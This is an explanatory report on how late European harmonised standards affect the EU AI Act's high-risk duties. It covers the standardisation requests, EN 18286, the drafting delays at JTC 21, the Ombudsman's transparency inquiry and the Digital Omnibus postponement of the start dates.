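# What happens to AI rules when technical standards arrive late

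## How EU law divides the work between legislation and technical standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Its most detailed duties fall on the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies and public bodies that develop such systems and put them on the market or into use under their own name. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in recruitment, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device.

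For high-risk AI systems, the Act sets general goals. Lawmakers left the technical detail to European standards bodies and expected the standards to exist before the duties began. The standards were not ready in time, and in July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties were due to apply, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) postponed those duties. EU laws on medical devices, radio equipment and construction products, and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, have also had duties ready before the detail. How much a late standard matters depends on the legal role of standards, which the EU mostly settled some forty years ago.

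### Goals in the law, detail in the standards

The European Commission briefly described the method in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry into the AI standards. Since 1985, under a policy known as the New Approach, EU product laws have set only essential requirements, which are the general duties a product must meet, such as managing risk or ensuring accuracy. Harmonised standards explain how to meet those requirements, and one or more of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write them at the Commission's request. Legislators therefore do not have to agree on test methods for every kind of toy or pacemaker, and a standards body can revise a standard when the technology changes without anyone reopening the law. The drawback is that a manufacturer who reads only the law learns little about what to build.

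Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider itself to run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products.

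Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. A company whose software ranks job applicants cannot tell from those words whether to measure accuracy against the choices of past recruiters, the later performance of the people hired, or something else, or how many errors are too many. Even a finished standard often won't set a percentage. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests a standard under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels, with metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The standard may therefore set the procedure and leave the number to the provider.

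### One standard, from request to citation

The first AI Act standard to travel the whole route was EN 18286, on the quality management systems that Article 17 requires.

The process begins when the Commission sends the standards bodies a formal standardisation request with a deadline. For AI, the Commission issued one to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025 to match the adopted text. The Commission listed ten areas, from risk management and datasets to cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the two bodies missed. It also required each standard to include an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and names any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. The standards bodies are private organisations and may decline a request, but they accepted the 2023 one.

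Drafting then passes to JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. One of its working groups wrote EN 18286. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers to explain the Act and flag problems early, but the Commission insists that they do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found faults in the level of technical detail and in how the standards fitted together. The Commission had also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard on managing AI, for Article 17, but rejected it because it rests on a different understanding of risk and serves a different purpose. BSI (2026), the British standards body, accordingly described EN 18286 as following the structure of Article 17 rather than the generic pattern of management standards.

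Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the committee's work. In response, the Commission cited a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission also conceded that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations, which weakens this evidence. Still, a body representing small businesses chairs the group that wrote EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed from the beginning.

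The public enquiry comes next, and anyone with an interest can read the draft and comment. EN 18286 entered this stage on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* record. The members of CEN and CENELEC, the national standards organisations of 34 countries, then vote on a final text. If it passes, they must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the later version, says the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Adoption followed on 12 July, and at the end of that month CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication.

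At this point companies can buy the standard and follow it, but it has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission must first assess it. Under its reviewers' checklist, the standard should agree with the legislation without reinterpreting it, its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce its tests. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This last criterion fits a quality management standard awkwardly. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". Some mismatch was unavoidable, because Article 17 is itself a duty on the company.

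If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. This step, called citation, gives the standard legal effect. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the legal effect of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, following Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

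EN 18286 took almost three years and five months from the first request to citation. Drafting up to the public enquiry took about two years and five months of that. Commission assessment took about three months after adoption, though a company might expect that step to be the bottleneck.

### What a cited standard is worth

Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman put this more strongly, describing manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". The Commission's questions-and-answers page on AI standards is closer to the Act, explaining that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority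 has to disprove conformity. An authority can still act against a system it finds dangerous.

The presumption also covers only what the standard covers, and for EN 18286 it is unclear whether this includes Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's announcement presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity "especially" with that article, which is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 40(1), however, attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). In practice, an authority would probably give heavy weight to a standard that the Commission had requested and cited for Article 17, but on the literal wording the presumption for that article is less secure than the announcement implies.

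Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet the requirements in some other way and prove it with its own evidence. The requirements also apply whether or not a standard exists. Nothing in Articles 9 to 15 makes them conditional on one, and Article 43, on conformity assessment, expressly provides a procedure for cases where harmonised standards "do not exist". That procedure would be pointless if the requirements applied only once standards were available. To delay a requirement until then, lawmakers have to change the date from which it applies.

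The Act does contain a fallback. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 41*, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it issues itself, and a system that follows them earns the same presumption. The conditions are tight. The Commission must already have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
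- the standards missed the deadline;
- they deal insufficiently with fundamental rights;
- they do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements in question, with none expected "within a reasonable period". The Commission therefore arguably has no power to step in if a standard is two years late but plausibly a few months from citation. The Act does not define what period is reasonable.

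Common specifications are also somewhat less voluntary than standards. A provider that departs from them must justify why its own solution is at least equivalent, while Article 40 imposes no such duty on a provider that does not follow a harmonised standard. Common specifications are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

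### Two providers and a missing standard

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law. In some cases the provider does this alone, which the Act calls internal control. In others it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such checks. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* sets out which procedure applies, and under it a missing standard can change a provider's legal position as well as its workload.

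Once the high-risk duties apply (the new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027), a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will normally assess its own compliance. Recruitment falls under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for all of those points. The company reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, and can sell the software once it concludes that the software meets Articles 9 to 15. If a full set of cited standards is available, the company follows them and gains the presumption of conformity. Without them, its duties and the procedure are the same, but it has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate and assemble the evidence, and an authority may later disagree. It will probably spend more on lawyers and testing. In either case, no outsider examines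 the software before sale unless the Commission uses its power under Article 43(6) to extend notified-body checks to these uses.

A company that sells remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a railway station crowd against a database, falls under point 1 of Annex III, which Article 43(1) treats differently. If the company has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If neither exists, a notified body must assess its quality management system and technical documentation. The same applies if the company applies only part of the existing standards or ignores available common specifications. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body's assessment is mandatory only for the restricted part.

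For this second company, then, a missing standard makes the law stricter. Following EN 18286 would not by itself restore the choice, because the company must show compliance with the whole of Section 2, and matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity belong to other standards. Nor does the notified body escape the original difficulty. Its assessors face the same undefined "appropriate level of accuracy" and have to form a view without a standard to measure against. There must also be a notified body to go to. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the lawmakers gave delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for changing the Act. A provider that needs an outside assessment and cannot get one cannot lawfully sell, however good its system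 is. (If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, the relevant market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

A similar problem can arise for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. If the product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) allows that option only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Section 2. A gap in the AI standards may therefore make outside assessment necessary even when the product law alone would not require it. The Omnibus reworded Article 43(3) but did not relax this condition.

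### Keeping the date, moving it, or finding a substitute

When a standard is late, lawmakers can keep the original date for the duties to apply. The recruitment company then assesses itself against the text of the Act alone, and the biometric company looks for a notified body. People affected by these systems get the protection on time, but its quality depends on what providers and assessors can manage without detailed guidance.

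Lawmakers can instead postpone the duties, as the EU did for high-risk AI. Both companies gain time, and the biometric company may regain its choice of procedure if the standards appear before the new deadline. In the meantime, people ranked by the recruitment software or scanned by the cameras go without the protection of these duties.

Another response is to supply a substitute for the missing standard. This can be common specifications, Commission guidance, or a code of practice, a voluntary text that the AI Act uses for some other duties. These substitutes differ considerably in legal weight. Common specifications would give the biometric company both the presumption and the option of internal control, whereas guidance might help it understand Article 15 but would still leave it needing a notified body. Lawmakers can combine these responses. In one recital of the Omnibus, the European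 Parliament and Council moved the dates and also called the timely availability of guidance, standards, common specifications and codes of practice important for compliance.

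## The European standards for high-risk AI systems, 2023 to 2026

### Two requests, two missed deadlines

The Commission's first standardisation request for AI, M/593 of 22 May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, just under two years. The leaders of JTC 21 were already asking how to build solid harmonised standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years" in a 2024 CEN-CENELEC presentation, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*. That year Danish Standards, which provides the committee's secretariat, was still telling audiences to expect a series of AI standards in early 2025.

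By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" to the Commission. The Commission took until January 2025 to circulate a draft of a new request, *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215*, and until 23 June to adopt the final version, M/613. By then the April deadline had passed. The new deadline, 31 August 2025, was less than ten weeks away and was never realistic, since CEN-CENELEC had said in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026, according to Cynthia Kroet's Euronews article *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*.

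CEN and CENELEC also missed the second deadline, and sources differ on its date. In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat briefed member state officials with slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), that give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision. The secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. By late October 2026, only one had arrived.

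M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. If drafts are unfinished then, the Commission will presumably have to extend the request or issue a third one.

### Ten areas and one finished standard

The ten areas in the request closely follow the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the European Commission attached demanding conditions to them. The standards should form one connected system, because the requirements affect each other. For example, a decision about training data changes what a human overseer needs to watch for. The standards should contain test methods and criteria that others can verify objectively. They should work in any sector, offer providers a range of technical options, and not conflict with existing standards for products such as medical devices. They should help to minimise risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Technical documentation (Article 11) gets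 no standard of its own, so the other standards have to cover it, particularly the one on quality management.

A text is a working draft and then a committee draft before it goes to public enquiry. Where the international bodies ISO and IEC lead the work, the draft put to the main ballot is called a "draft international standard". CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, so outsiders follow progress mainly through newsletters, catalogues and the enquiries themselves. The fullest public account is the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads a JTC 21 task group on widening participation. Most of the stages below come from the newsletter's November 2025 edition. The entries for May 2026 come from *M/613*, a page in iTeh Standards' commercial catalogue.

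| Area requested | Article | Main drafts | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | AI risk management | Working group still settling objections to the text (November 2025) |
| Datasets | 10 | Dataset quality and governance; managing bias | Working drafts tentatively due in December 2025 |
| Logging | 12 | ISO/IEC 24970; prEN 18229-1 | ISO/IEC 24970: draft available (May 2026). prEN 18229-1: in drafting, with a new scope (November 2025) |
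| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-1 | As above |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 | As above |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2; evaluation of computer vision; evaluation of language processing | prEN 18229-2: in drafting, with a new scope (November 2025). Computer vision: draft available (May 2026). Language processing: committee draft (November 2025) |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2; ISO/IEC 24029-3 on neural networks | prEN 18229-2: as above. ISO/IEC 24029-3: international ballot due in November 2025 |
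| Cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity specification for AI systems | Commission previewing the text before enquiry (November 2025) |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework | In development (September 2025) |

Several of these drafts have probably advanced since then, but only EN 18286 had been completed by 21 October 2026, the date of the latest update to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

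JTC 21 has also started a technical report, numbered 18347, that will explain how the standards fit together and what kinds of requirements to expect. ETUC describes it as a way to soften the effect of delays. It may help companies plan, but according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements and give no legal presumption of conformity.

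### Why the drafting took so long

The short deadline explains much of the delay. If a standard of this kind normally takes three to five years, as the JTC 21 presentation implied, work that began in May 2023 would finish between May 2026 and May 2028. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, near the start of that range. The remaining standards are late by the Commission's dates but not yet by the usual pace of such work. Even at that pace, they could arrive after December 2027, when the postponed duties for recruitment software and the other listed uses begin.

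An ambitious deadline doesn't explain why some drafts are so far behind others. Participants and the Commission give several further reasons, which are not equally convincing.

Almost everyone who explains the delay mentions novelty. The European Commission (2025), answering questions from Corporate Europe Observatory, accepted that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, thinks the regulator is asking for standards in areas that have no existing state of the art. An article in The European Files makes a similar point about trustworthiness, on which there is still no scientific consensus. The order in which the drafts advanced fits this explanation quite well. In November 2025 the texts on quality management, cybersecurity and logging, which engineers and auditors have handled for decades, were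 at or near the point where outsiders could comment. The texts on datasets and bias were still waiting for a working draft. A committee writing a standard on bias has to decide what counts as unfair treatment and how a provider should measure it, and laboratory testing can't settle those questions.

Risk management has been harder to standardise, even though other industries have standards on it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) records that the working group expected to borrow from the one for medical devices. Eighteen months later, the group was still dealing with objections to the core of the text, probably because the borrowed methods deal with physical harm and are less helpful to a provider who has to judge how severe it is when software wrongly rejects a job applicant.

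The claim that there was little international material to adopt is weaker. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the international standards under consideration already partly covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 had plans for many of the remaining gaps. CEN also says the committee's job includes adopting such standards where they exist. But under M/613, the standards bodies may not build on an ISO or IEC standard unless its definitions and objectives are compatible with the Act, and the Commission had already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 on such grounds. ETUC reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had also declined that year to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Starting afresh was therefore partly a European choice. It may well have been right, given how differently the Act treats risk, but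 it took longer. ISO-led drafts on logging and robustness were close to an international ballot while the scope of the European framework for the same subjects was still changing. EN 18286 does not fit this pattern, because it is purely European and finished first.

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, though the secretariat's slides mention organisations from more than 20. Inexperience may have mattered more than size. The secretariat told the Council that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards, and the 2024 presentation lists "People who can write (!)" among the talents the committee needed. One member of the risk management group wrote a style guide for newcomers. Size also can't explain the difference between drafts, since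 the same working group agreed the quality management text unanimously on 14 October 2025 but was still struggling with risk management.

The labour available for writing the standards is difficult to assess from outside. Standards bodies do not normally pay the experts who write for them, so employers or grants have to pay for their time. According to the European Commission, the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, the consumer body, and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work, including AI. Smith also blames the limited resources of the standards organisations. The subject and timing of one draft suggest that the committee took on too much work. The draft, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, went out to public enquiry on 18 September 2025, although none of the ten areas in the Commission's request covers that subject. EN 18286, the first of the requested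 standards to reach public enquiry, did so six weeks later.

The need for consensus explains little of the delay by itself, because it applies to every European standard. It slows work most when the text keeps changing, as it did here. JTC 21 worked from a draft law until the summer of 2024. In its February 2025 review, the Commission also found problems with the drafts' structure and scope. In November 2025, after both deadlines had passed, JTC 21 had only recently approved new scopes for the two parts of prEN 18229, which are supposed to cover half of the ten areas: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The new scopes were probably at least partly a response to the Commission's criticism. If so, the committee spent a good part of the delay rewriting, which more staff or a smaller committee would not have prevented.

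### The shortcuts of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stopped registering new AI projects except those that served the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments. ETUC notes that the Boards acknowledged a market need for some of the projects they held back.

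Two weeks later, at a meeting on 14–16 October, they went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a package meant to make the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. It has two main parts:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the most delayed drafts, then passes them to the working groups "for information and final comments".
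- If the national members vote in favour of a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it directly, without the formal vote that normally follows.

Some experts in the working groups objected, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of their concerns. Smith describes heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, and a tension between speed and broad consensus. Consensus in standards work requires drafters to try to resolve serious objections, including those from people who would lose a vote. Under the October package, working group members who used to write the text review someone else's instead. When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, they also skip the round of revision before it. If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a test for bias missed a common kind of discrimination, the working group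 would normally have to consider the comment before the standard came out, but with the vote skipped, CEN and CENELEC would leave it for the next version.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures are exceptional and temporary, and that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests before deciding. They also said that the working groups still see every draft and that the public enquiry stays open to everyone. JTC 21 is to start preparing the next version of each standard immediately after publication, and will deal with the enquiry comments then.

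This is a fair answer on the drafting group, since someone has to write the text and sixty people can still properly consider a draft written by six. It is less convincing on the vote, because a promise to fix the next version does nothing for people affected by systems that follow the current one, and the next version may take years. However, a draft qualifies for the shortcut only if the national members have already backed it, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard with serious faults.

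The shortcuts have produced few results so far. EN 18286's own working group agreed its text on the day the Boards' meeting began, so that standard does not show whether the drafting group works. None of the six delayed drafts had become a published standard by 21 October 2026, three weeks into CEN and CENELEC's target quarter. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties eased some of the pressure, although the December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) predicted that it would not significantly affect JTC 21's work.

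### EN 18286: published in July, cited in October

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and it took legal effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Some accounts merge the two dates. European Parliament Research, for instance, gives October 2026 as the date of publication. Because of the gap, a provider that followed the standard in August or September had good procedures but no presumption of conformity. This made little practical difference because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The gap will matter more for standards that come out close to December 2027, when those duties begin. If the Commission again takes about three months to cite a standard after its adoption, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by about the beginning of September 2027 for it to have legal effect in time.

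The standard sets requirements, with guidance on meeting them, for how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector define, run and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC lists its main subjects as governance, control over a system's life cycle, documentation, and consistency in how an organisation develops and maintains its systems. The Commission's request also called for the standard to include post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a system performs once customers are using it. To meet the standard, the company that sells software for ranking job applicants would need written procedures for matters such as who approves a new version of the model, what tests it must pass first, and what happens when an employer reports that it is rejecting suitable people.

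EN 18286 does not specify how accurate the company's model must be or how to test it for bias. Those points are left to standards that are still being drafted. Article 17 of the Act requires a provider's quality management system to include the technical specifications the provider will apply and, where harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant requirements, the other means it will use to comply. For now, a provider following EN 18286 has to work out those means for nearly everything in Articles 9 to 15.

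Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act, determines what the presumption of conformity can cover. CEN-CENELEC's announcement names only Article 17, for which the presumption is uncertain. The Commission also wanted the quality management standard to help cover Article 11, on technical documentation, which falls clearly within the part of the Act to which the presumption applies. If the annex lists Article 11, the standard gives providers firmer legal protection than the announcement suggests. If it lists only Article 17, the benefit is mostly practical.

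### The Ombudsman's inquiry into a closed process

In May 2025, while JTC 21 was struggling with its drafts, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who was writing them. It asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which handles risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. CEN-CENELEC's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, so an employee of a large AI company would appear there only as, for example, a French or German delegate.

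The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to have the experts' affiliations published, make consultants name the clients they represent, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. These rules would resemble the ones the Commission applies to its own expert groups.

The complainant's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The complainant reasoned that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who makes them and how.

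The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about how high-risk AI should work, as well as technical ones. She also found it hard to reconcile the case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce.

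The Commission answered on 12 February 2026. It now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It conceded little on openness. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it cites the standard, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that the rules on expert groups would shut out AI companies and their technical knowledge, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

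That last point is a good reason not to ban company experts, but a weak one for keeping their employers' names private, since engineers can disclose their employer and still help write a standard. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

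On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to involve more of civil society, and meaningfully reviewed the substance of finished standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to push for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

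The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission regards the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as theirs to decide. Outsiders may therefore continue to learn about most AI standards only when the enquiry opens. Much then depends on the Commission's review of the finished text, which it has so far completed for one AI Act standard. If CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without a formal vote, that review will be the last check before the text gains legal effect.

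## The Digital Omnibus on AI and the postponed obligations

By November 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines for the AI standards, and the main high-risk duties were due to begin in less than nine months. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying those duties (COM(2025) 836). The Parliament and the Council removed the proposal's most unusual feature, and the amended text became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026.

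### A start date that waited for the Commission

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would have begun six months after that decision for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and twelve months after it for AI inside the regulated products of Annex I. If the Commission decided late or not at all, the duties would have begun anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

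If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 February 2027, the company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, and a maker of medical devices with high-risk AI from 1 February 2028. A decision on 1 July 2027 would not have affected the recruitment company, because the six months would have ended on 1 January 2028, after the final date of 2 December 2027. It would still have moved the device maker's start date forward from 2 August to 1 July 2028.

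The mechanism could therefore start the duties earlier than the final dates but never later, and for Annex III systems not much earlier. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. Even if it had kept the mechanism and the Commission had adopted its decision that day, the duties for recruitment software would have begun on 27 January 2027, about ten months before the final date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for Annex III systems.

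The proposal was vague about what counted as adequate. The measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, so the Commission could have started the countdown to the obligations without any cited standard if it thought its guidelines were good enough. It was already preparing many guidelines, on subjects that included the classification of systems, the high-risk requirements and simpler quality management for smaller companies. This flexibility was awkward because the Commission would have written much of the guidance and then ruled on whether it was sufficient, with no test of adequacy and no deadline.

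The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. That is hard to accept, because within four months the Council and the Parliament's committees had both settled on a different option, and the EU's data protection authorities had suggested another. The Commission also expected no change in the AI Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the proposal did not change the substantive requirements or the range of regulated systems. But postponing a requirement does change its impact, because it protects nobody until it applies. In the memorandum with the proposal, the Commission estimates that the whole package would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but it gives no figure for the protection that people would lose in the meantime.

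### Why Parliament and Council chose fixed dates

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the Parliament's work on the proposal. *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by early February 2026 both wanted fixed dates that the Commission could not bring forward. The Council reached the same position on 13 March, according to *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees followed five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Both institutions set the deadlines at the latest dates the Commission had proposed.

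The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives the reason for the postponement as "predictability and legal certainty". Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise describes both institutions' concern that companies would not know when the rules took effect.

The concern was reasonable, because six months is a short time to set up a quality management system, test a product against seven articles of law and, for some biometric systems, find a notified body and pass its assessment. A company could have gambled on the Commission acting later, but a careful one would have had to prepare for the earliest possible date. The exemption for products already on the market would have moved as well, since the Commission had tied it to the same start date. A company planning in 2026 to launch a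 product in September 2027 could not have known whether that product would be exempt.

Fixed dates also suited companies because they ruled out an early start. FESI, the European sporting goods federation, had asked the two lead members for this change, and the European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* called it a key positive amendment. The people an early start would have protected probably lost little. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one AI standard, so a decision early enough to matter would have had to rest mostly on guidelines.

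The Commission's proposal would have let the duties start early if the tools for meeting them were ready. From December 2027, the duties for recruitment software would have applied with or without standards, as they will under the adopted text. Fixed dates therefore remove only the possibility of an earlier start, which weakens a possible objection that they abandon the Commission's best idea, connecting the duties to those tools. In recital 40, the Parliament and the Council added that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in time. A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself, and this one does not provide for what happens if the Commission fails.

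### Adoption, six days before the deadline

The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both institutions already agreed on the dates, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over the products in Annex I held up a deal expected in late April. They reached one in the early hours of 7 May. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* notes that both sides had made it a priority to finish before 2 August, because otherwise the high-risk duties would have begun that day with no cited standards.

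Secondary accounts do not always agree on when the reform was adopted. European Parliament Research, for instance, gives 29 May 2026, which is before the Parliament's final vote. The Regulation itself records that the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The two presidents signed the text on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The reform was meant to make the law more predictable, but for eight months companies had to prepare for a deadline they expected lawmakers to move.

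In the final vote, 423 members were in favour and 57 against, while 174 abstained, far more abstentions than in March. The vote is a poor measure of opinion on the delay because the package also contained a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a change to the treatment of machinery, and a short transition for marking AI-generated content. The two members who led the work described the result differently. Kokalari told the Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament, while McNamara stressed that the Act's basic structure had survived.

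| | Listed uses (Annex III) | AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Start under the adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Length of postponement | 16 months | 12 months |

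The new dates apply to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections set out which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems). The only exception is Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification.

The postponement therefore also covers duties that do not depend on the missing standards. Article 26(11), for example, requires an organisation to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer does not need a European standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, but this duty, like the rest, now applies only from December 2027.

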